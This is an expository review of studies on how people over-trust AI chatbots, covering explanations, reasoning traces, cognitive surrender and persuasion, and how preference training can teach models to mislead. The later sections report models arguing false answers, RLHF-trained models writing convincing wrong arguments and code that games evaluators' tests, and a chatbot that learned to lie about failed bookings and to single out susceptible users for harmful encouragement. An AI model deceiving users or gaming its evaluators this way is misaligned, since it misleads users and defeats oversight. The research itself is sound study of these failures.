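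A model can also show doubt by declining to answer, and current models differ widely in how often they do so. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience to measure what it calls the hallucination rate, which is how often a model guesses on the questions it fails to answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at its maximum effort setting, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

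These rates cover only the questions that the model didn't get right, so they are not overall error rates. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 hard questions. If one answers 59% of the other 40 anyway, it gives about 24 wrong answers, and 28% of all its answers are wrong. If the other answers only 4% of them, it gives one or two wrong answers, or about 3% of its total. Users of the second model can safely trust nearly all of its answers, even though both models get the same number right.

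### Asking a chatbot and then explaining

People may also misjudge their own understanding after reading a chatbot's explanation. *Overconfidence without Understanding* tested this with 102 university students, using a version of Rozenblit and Keil's procedure for the illusion of explanatory depth. The students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, wrote their explanations, and then rated them. Before predicting, one group asked a custom version of ChatGPT the questions and received texts that the researchers had checked in advance. A second group received the same texts without asking, and a third received nothing.

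The ratings fell furthest in the group that had used the chatbot, so these students had overestimated their understanding the most. They also wrote less accurate explanations than the students who had just been given the texts, according to both human coders and automatic measures.

Earlier experiments with search engines did not show whether searching itself inflates confidence or whether a finished answer would do the same. In this experiment, both groups had the same finished answers, and the students who had asked for them still did worse. Something about asking seems to matter, perhaps because people read a text less carefully when they can request it again. But the sample was small, with 102 students in three groups, so the experiment needs repeating.

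Using AI doesn't always make people overrate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test, and every group's average prediction was too low. People who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by an average of 0.93 questions, and those who had used an ordinary assistant by 0.53. This difference could be due to chance. The two groups were also about equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

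### Thirteen right answers that felt like seventeen

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, at least once on each problem. They solved 13.0 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, and an earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI had averaged 9.5.

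Participants were 82% confident in their right answers and 77% confident in their wrong ones, so their confidence was only a weak guide to which answers were wrong. When describing how they worked, 59% said they relied heavily on the chatbot, often by pasting in the question and accepting the reply. Some researchers call this wholesale acceptance "cognitive surrender."

In the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, ChatGPT improved people's scores without making them more overconfident on average. The researchers recruited 452 more people, had about half of them work without AI, and promised everyone a bonus for estimating their score accurately. The AI group solved an average of 13.3 problems and estimated 17.1, while the others solved 9.7 and estimated 13.6, so both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four problems.

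In both studies, AI users who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores by more. The correlations were about 0.2, which means that technical understanding accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in overestimation. Technical understanding was also self-reported, and people who overrate their test scores may overrate their knowledge of AI as well. The finding suggests that people who feel well informed about AI are no less prone to overconfidence, but it gives no reason to think that learning about AI makes anyone overconfident.

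### Explanations, contradictions and sources

Experiments can show the effect of an explanation more directly by adding or removing it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. They chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

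| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. The increase was larger for right answers, so the explanations raised average accuracy, but only by about three points. They had a larger effect on whether people wanted to ask more. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 28% when it explained the wrong answer. Nguyen's account of clarity as a signal to stop inquiring would predict this drop.

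Sources worked better, because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. Those who did were more often correct when Theta was wrong (37% versus 24%), although people who click may be more careful in general. The links in the experiment also led to real and mostly accurate pages, which a chatbot's links don't always do.

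Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One gave the population of Brazil as 213 million and that of South America as 430 million, but also included the claim that over two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it did not. Some clearly noticed the contradictions, but most accepted the answer anyway. The difference may partly reflect the particular questions, since only three had self-contradictory explanations.

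### What users gain from seeing a model's reasoning

Developers often show users a model's reasoning trace or a summary of it. Two studies from May 2026 tested whether this helps people spot mistakes.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Five groups of 25 people each saw a different format: the answer alone, the answer with the model's full reasoning trace, the answer with a summary of the trace, the answer with an argument that it was right, or the answer with arguments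 both for and against it. The researchers defined false trust as the share of a person's accepted answers that were wrong.

| Format | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

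Arguments for and against produced the least false trust, and showing no explanation produced the most. People accepted wrong answers equally often with the full trace and with the answer alone, but the trace made them accept more of the right answers. These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. A fairer conclusion is that the traces didn't help people reject wrong answers.

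The two-sided format's advantage is also uncertain. Each format received only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a seven-point difference could easily arise by chance. On false trust, the two-sided format did better than the full trace by just one point. The format is still promising because it shows readers the case against an answer, which gives them somewhere to start checking.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. When they found a full trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Feeling that they had followed the reasoning made people trust the answer more, but did not help them judge whether it was right.

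In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people solved ten law-school problems with an assistant that was right on only five of them. One group saw only the assistant's answers, one also saw a summary of its reasoning, and one saw the full reasoning trace and then pressed a button to reveal the answer.

The answer-only group solved 6.2 problems, the summary group 6.1 and the full-trace group 5.5, but all three thought they had solved about eight. The full-trace group overestimated the most, by 2.4 problems, compared with 1.7 for the answer-only group. Anyone who copied every answer would have scored five, and the full-trace group's score was the closest to that. Both kinds of trace raised trust in the assistant but did not make people better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

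The comparison is flawed for the full-trace group. GPT-5, which served the other two groups, shows only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers took the full traces from a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. They chose problems on which both models scored the same, but the smaller model may have written more confusing traces, and only this group had to press a button to see the answer. The comparison between summaries and answers alone is more reliable because GPT-5 produced both. In that comparison, the summaries increased trust without improving performance.

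Full traces went with better judgments in one study and worse scores in the other. Differences between the participants may explain some of this. Palod and colleagues chose people who could seldom solve the problems, so any explanation gave them some basis for judging. The participants in *Explaining Too Much?* could solve some of theirs, and a long trace may have replaced their own thinking. Several complained about the length, and one asked the chatbot to "dumb it down". About a fifth of the full-trace group said they worked out an answer first and then compared it with the model's reasoning.

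In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) suggest that traces raise trust because phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" resemble a person thinking, which makes it seem natural to leave the thinking to the model. They add that people defer only if they also believe the model knows more than they do. They recommend that people stop asking models to give reasons for their outputs. This goes further than the experiments justify, since the graduates judged answers somewhat better with any of the explanations than with none, and people need some account of an answer to check it.

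### Scientists as users

Most people in these experiments were working outside their own field, but Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that scientists are at risk too. They describe four roles that researchers hope AI will fill: summarizing the literature and suggesting hypotheses, standing in for human participants, analysing large amounts of data, and reviewing papers. In each role, AI seems able to overcome a human limit, such as lack of time or personal bias, so scientists are tempted to treat it as a trusted colleague. Because people tend to feel they understand what others in their community understand, scientists may then mistake the tool's abilities for their own.

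Messeri and Crockett expect this to produce the illusion of explanatory depth and two other illusions. In an illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those they can test with AI. For example, a psychologist who replaces human participants with simulated ones can study only what a model can express in words. In an illusion of objectivity, scientists believe that an AI tool has no point of view, although it reflects the data and the people that shaped it. If many researchers share these illusions, a field may come to favour the questions and methods that suit AI, which would lead it to publish more research but understand less.

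This argument is based on earlier research on human knowledge, not on an experiment with scientists. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) have since found some evidence for the predicted narrowing of science by analysing 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI-assisted work covered an almost 5% smaller range of topics. Much of that AI was older machine learning, which needs large datasets and so draws researchers to topics where the data already exist. The study didn't measure what the scientists believed they understood, so it didn't test whether they had illusions of understanding.

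Scientists have an advantage over most of the participants above because they can check many answers against what they know. The graduates in the study by Palod and colleagues, with no explanation to read, correctly judged 80% of answers to the few problems they said they could solve at once. They correctly judged 47% of answers to problems they had no idea how to solve. Scientists' advantage shrinks when they use AI outside their specialty.

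## People who follow an assistant's wrong answers

Many people in the experiments on explanations could not have solved the problems themselves, so they had little to check a chatbot's answer against. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles that anyone can solve with a little arithmetic, and people with an assistant still often accepted its answer. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand part of a task to a tool such as a calculator but keep thinking about the result.

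### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to test whether people check their first thought. The technology news site Gizmodo gives a well-known example: if five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time and all 100 run at once. The tempting wrong answer is 100 minutes. Shaw and Nave used reworded puzzles of this type, which people are less likely to recognize.

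The three experiments had preregistered hypotheses and covered 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. In the first, 359 people each solved seven puzzles in a university laboratory. A third worked alone, and the rest could choose whether to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, in a chat window. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short and confident explanation.

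People consulted the assistant on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The 80% figure overstates the assistant's influence, because many people would have given the same tempting answer without help. Accuracy is a better measure. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including puzzles on which they didn't consult it.

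The assistant also made people more confident. At the end, people who had worked alone were 65% confident in their answers on average, while those who had used the assistant were 77% confident, a difference of nearly 12 points. The assistant was right about half the time, so its users solved about 51% of the puzzles, only about five points more than people working alone. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after every puzzle and were about as confident when the assistant was wrong as when it was right.

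### When surrender pays

Shaw and Nave stress that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a statistically better system may be the best choice. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave said more bluntly that if the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it".

Their results allow an estimate of how good the assistant has to be. If it is right on a share *p* of the puzzles, people who have access to it will solve, in per cent:

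71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*)

This equals 45.8%, the share that people solved alone, when *p* is 14.3 ÷ 39.5, or about 0.36. So people with this assistant would do better than people without it if it was right more than about 36% of the time.

To benefit, someone who copied every answer would need an assistant that was right more than 45.8% of the time. The participants could benefit from a less accurate one, probably because they rejected its wrong answers more often than its right ones and may have asked for help mostly with puzzles they would have got wrong anyway.

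A chatbot that is right 90% of the time easily passes both thresholds. If people used it as they did in the experiment, they would solve about 67% of the puzzles, far more than they would alone. But they would solve 90% if they copied every answer, so with an assistant this good they would lose more by following it too rarely than too often.

The calculation has to be made separately for each kind of question, because a chatbot's accuracy in one subject can differ greatly from its average. It also counts every mistake equally, although a wrong answer about a dose of medicine can do far more harm than a right one does good. Under the stricter standard Nave proposes in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a good AI system should help people when it is right and do them no harm when it is wrong.

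### Haste, payment and feedback

The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the one puzzle where nobody could use the assistant, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People with the limit consulted the assistant on 50% of the puzzles, compared with 54% for those without, although Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to increase reliance on it. Correct answers from the assistant could make up for the lost time. People with the limit who consulted it at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right, but only 12% when it was wrong.

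In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. These participants were better at telling good advice from bad. They rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its right ones.

They had also become much better at solving puzzles alone, so the assistant had to meet a higher standard. The last column below gives the result of the earlier calculation for each group.

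| Group | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with assistant right | Accuracy with assistant wrong | How often the assistant must be right to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, control | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

When the assistant was wrong, the paid group scored about 19 points lower than when working alone, and the control group about 12 points lower. Payment and feedback made people resist bad advice more often, but the paid group's scores still fell further because they were higher when working alone. The figures for working alone in the third experiment are rough, because each person solved only one puzzle without the assistant. It is also unclear whether the money or the feedback made the difference, since the same people got both.

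People who said they trusted AI were the most likely to adopt its wrong answers. In the first experiment, among people who asked the assistant for help and got a wrong answer, those whose trust was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the odds of adopting it as those with average trust. However, Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so people may have reported trusting AI partly because they had just relied on it. People who did well on a short reasoning test were less likely to adopt wrong answers. So were people who enjoy effortful thinking, partly because they consulted the assistant less. In the second experiment, among people who had asked for advice, only trust predicted whether they followed it.

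### Giving up "I don't know"

Sometimes it is best to leave a hard question unanswered. Unlike Shaw and Nave's work, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured whether people do this, in five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. These details seldom appear in online text, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got the answers wrong. Participants could write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

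In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined only 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Across the groups not paid for accuracy, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with it. One of the experiments also measured confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

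Three of the experiments paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one, and paid nothing for declining. In the experiment that reminded people of these terms before every question, payment raised the share of questions they declined:

| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| No payment for accuracy | 32% | 2% |
| Payment for accuracy | 41% | 8% |

Among people with access to the AI, payment also reduced how often they consulted it and made their answers more accurate, but they still got only 16% right, compared with 27% for paid people without AI. If every other attempted answer was wrong, people with AI lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, and people without it lost about 3 cents. In the final experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it often does in search engines, and paid participants declined 7% of the questions,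 compared with 39% without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the AI's advice can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Under the payment rule, answering is a good bet for anyone who thinks they are more than 50% likely to be right. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with AI were 73.5% confident on average, so they were right to answer given their confidence, but wrong to be so confident.

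The results here also depend on the choice of questions. If the AI had usually been right, people would have scored better by answering instead of saying "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether people would say "I don't know" as rarely with a reliable assistant. Their participants never learned which answers were correct, so even someone who had followed six wrong suggestions had no clear reason to stop.

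### Learning whom to trust

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad assistant over several conversations. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

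The adviser in the first three experiments was usually OpenAI's GPT-4.5, told to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation (ground-truth feedback), while others got no feedback.

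The fifth question differed between experiments. In the first two, the participant had been unsure about it, and the adviser's answer was right for about half of participants. In the third, it was the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so everyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

| Participant's view of the fifth question | Feedback | Switched if adviser had always been right | Switched if it had been right half the time | Switched if it had always been wrong |
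|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

People's trust depended on the adviser's record when they got feedback, as it should in a test that varies the adviser's reliability, but the record made no detectable difference without feedback. The gap between 38% and 48% in the last row could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer an adviser that is always wrong.

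Even with feedback, 61% of the unsure participants sided with an adviser that had been wrong all four times. About 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. The unsure participants followed the adviser this often even though they rated it as unreliable, at 2.5 on a scale of 1 to 7. On questions with two options, anyone who realizes that an adviser is always wrong can choose the other answer.

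Feedback also put people at risk of trusting a wrong answer. Two thirds of the participants whose adviser had been right four times followed its advice and gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of. The adviser's record was a reasonable basis for trust, since an adviser that was guessing would get four such questions right only one time in 16, but it gave no sign that the fifth answer would be false.

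Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and is "lost rather than gained". This fits the unsure participants, who were already easy to persuade without feedback. It fits the confident participants less well, because they followed a reliable adviser 67% of the time with feedback and 38% without it. This suggests that seeing an adviser proved right can also build trust.

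People without feedback still resisted the adviser more often when it was wrong. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But people who had resisted its false claims were no more suspicious of it in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

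The design may have made learning harder than it is in everyday life. People can often judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them on subjects they know well. The researchers removed this clue by choosing equal numbers of questions that each participant had confidently answered correctly and incorrectly. They also picked questions that most people find hard. Students in a pilot study got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

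In other ways, bad advice is harder to recognize in everyday life than in the study. Someone who follows advice about diet or savings may wait years for the result, and a job applicant who is turned down can't tell whether the chatbot's advice was to blame. Even in the study, participants couldn't learn from the feedback why the adviser was wrong. It had been instructed to mislead them, but they thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes.

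The participants in these three experiments were psychology students at one American university. They were not paid for accuracy and gave their second answers immediately after each conversation. Payment might have made them more careful, as it did in the other studies. The model's instructions matter more for interpreting the results, because an ordinary assistant doesn't usually defend its mistakes at any cost and may back down when a user objects. The switching rates therefore show how persuasive a determined adviser can be, rather than how often ordinary errors mislead people.

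### Human advisers and flattery

In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers. They recruited 386 American adults online, some of whom played the adviser. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. Across all the conversations, people ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. In first conversations, before either kind of adviser had a track record, the chatbot persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%.

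A good record increased agreement with the chatbot much more than agreement with human advisers. In the final conversation, 90% of people sided with a chatbot that had always been right, and 55% sided with one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

These human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge of the questions, and about half the time they had to argue against an answer they themselves had given. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the chatbot's. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the chatbot. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The experiment shows that people trusted a chatbot more than untrained strangers, which may be sensible, but it does not show how a chatbot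 would compare with a doctor or a physics teacher.

Jones and colleagues also used another model to label what happened in 3,563 conversations, and found that flattery was the tactic most consistently associated with success. When a chatbot flattered someone in its first message, the odds that it would persuade them were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for what the person had said first and how confident they had been. This doesn't show that flattery caused the success, because the chatbots weren't randomly assigned to flatter people and may have flattered those who already seemed ready to agree. Flattery also wasn't necessary, since GPT-5 persuaded most people while flattering them in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

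### When the truth has an advantage

Jones and colleagues found that true claims had only a limited advantage over false ones in persuading people. They combined the first and last conversations from all four experiments, where the adviser's record could not explain the difference. Chatbots that disagreed with people persuaded 81% of them when the chatbot was right and 71% when it was wrong. If the advantage were much larger, people could often avoid being misled without knowing an adviser's record.

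The truth's advantage depended on how confident people had been in their original answer. Jones and colleagues estimated it at about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. It grew mostly because people who were right became harder to persuade as their confidence rose. Calling oneself an expert in the subject didn't predict resistance, but enjoying effortful thinking did, as Shaw and Nave had also found.

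Conversation seems to have been necessary for people to favor true answers over false ones. In part of the third experiment, the assistant stated an answer without arguing for it, and people were no more likely to accept a true answer than a false one. A false position may be harder to defend when someone can ask questions about it. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its day-10 size. The correct answer is day 9. When the model had to argue for day 5, it gave up its position in 54% of conversations.

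The advantage of arguing for the right answer may also depend on what the model would have answered without instructions. A model that normally gives the right answer may argue for it more convincingly, so a model that had learned a falsehood might defend it just as well. Results from human advisers give some evidence that truth itself helps, since those who argued for the right answer were about as persuasive when they had originally got the question wrong (57%) as when they had got it right (55%).

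In the fourth experiment, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. The chatbot persuaded 78% and 63%, a smaller difference that could be due to chance. Participants' own confidence was also a poor guide on these questions. When they were at least 90% sure of an answer before any conversation, they were wrong 45% of the time.

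## Training a model on human approval

The chatbots in Jones and colleagues' experiments defended false answers because the researchers had told them to. Developers don't normally give such instructions, but they do train chatbots to write answers that people rate highly, and people sometimes rate wrong answers highly.

### How preference training works

The most common method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) describes it in three steps. First, people evaluate a set of answers, often by choosing the better of two. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgments. Finally, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use a reward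 model because asking people to judge every new answer would cost too much, but the reward model also reproduces people's mistakes.

Suppose 100 evaluators compare two answers to the passenger's question about how wings keep a plane up. One gives the tidy but false explanation that the air on top has to catch up with the air below, and the other is correct but harder to follow. Thirty evaluators know enough physics to choose the correct answer. The other 70 go by how clear each answer seems, and 56 of them choose the false one, so it wins 56 to 44. In the standard statistical model of such choices, the difference between two answers' rewards is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their votes, here ln(56 ÷ 44), or about 0.24.

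The last step of training can turn this small difference into a large one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealized version in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β represents how hard the developer pushes the chatbot towards high scores. If the chatbot originally gave the two answers equally often, it would now give the false one this often:

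| β | Share of false answers |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 92% |

If 38 of the evaluators had known the physics, the correct answer would have won narrowly, and the same training would have made the chatbot more accurate.

### A test with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether preference training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. In the reading task, a small language model, Llama-2-7B, answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. The researchers gave 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, three minutes to consult the passage and decide which answer was right. In the programming task, another small model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether each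 one worked. They could run the programs on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

The researchers trained two versions of the reading model. One used a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments. The other used a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Students in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest of its official tests.

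| Training | Change in approval | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved of more of the models' outputs, but the models' true accuracy barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, so the result can't be explained by a few gullible people.

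Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and one defended one answer at the start and the other at the end. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and any faults in their reasoning were subtler. Kim and colleagues had found that people accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, so training seems to have removed a useful clue. The model had also invented evidence before training, but its inventions became more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The model also picked out real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer.

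After training, the programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions. The students couldn't easily follow it, so they relied on their own tests. The model also made fewer of the obvious errors they looked for first. For one problem, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test the evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but passed all of the evaluator's.

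For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. Accuracy rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than under the other rewards. But because this reward depended only on the answer, the reading model's arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems with the reading task. During training, the software had cut the passages to less than a tenth of their average length. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. The language model therefore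 usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model had no way to recognize one, but the language model could still raise its score by giving answers that sounded plausible.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with full passages, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. With the full passages, the model could earn a higher reward by answering correctly.

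The critics did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether the new model's remaining mistakes were more convincing than before. They also retested only one of the three setups. In the programming task, the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. But they write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of their critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if such issues explained most of the effect there.

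In a reply published with that version, the original researchers defend the setup as realistic. They say that shortening texts is common in training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. But they didn't mention either choice in their paper, and presented the method as standard practice. The experiment is still good evidence of what training can do when the judge can't check the answers, as with most of the evaluators in the wing example, though it is poor evidence of how often this happens when developers train commercial chatbots.

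Shapira and colleagues provide better evidence on how often endorsing a mistake gets a higher reward than correcting it. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

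They then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased agreement with the user's mistake on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and reduced it on the others. Selecting for approval therefore made the chatbot more truthful on most prompts. Their analysis also implies that training has little effect on a model that almost always corrects a particular mistake, because it writes too few agreeing answers to reinforce.

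Shapira and colleagues suggest that evaluators may reward agreement with a mistake because they find the agreeing answer more supportive or because they believe the same falsehood themselves. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, as chatbot users do when they click a thumbs-up button. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this prediction.

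### Learning which users to mislead

User ratings are free for developers, who can use them to adapt a chatbot to different people's tastes. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes a simulation of training on such ratings. Language models played the users and rated the replies of a chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which the researchers retrained after each round of conversations.

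In one setting, the chatbot tried to book something for the user, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, users said they strongly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The chatbot had almost never encouraged such behavior before, but it learned to within a few rounds.

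Many real users would give such encouragement bad ratings, so the experiments included versions in which only some users rewarded it and the rest preferred sound advice. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to advise the others properly. It identified the susceptible users from background descriptions of their character, even when these didn't call them gullible. Encouraging everyone would have lost it the approval of the other 98%, so it could get the highest ratings only by treating the two groups differently.

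A developer could easily miss this behaviour. Someone who read 30 conversations at random would have about a 55% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users also did no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Two attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results:

- Adding examples from safety training did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests.
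- Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead.

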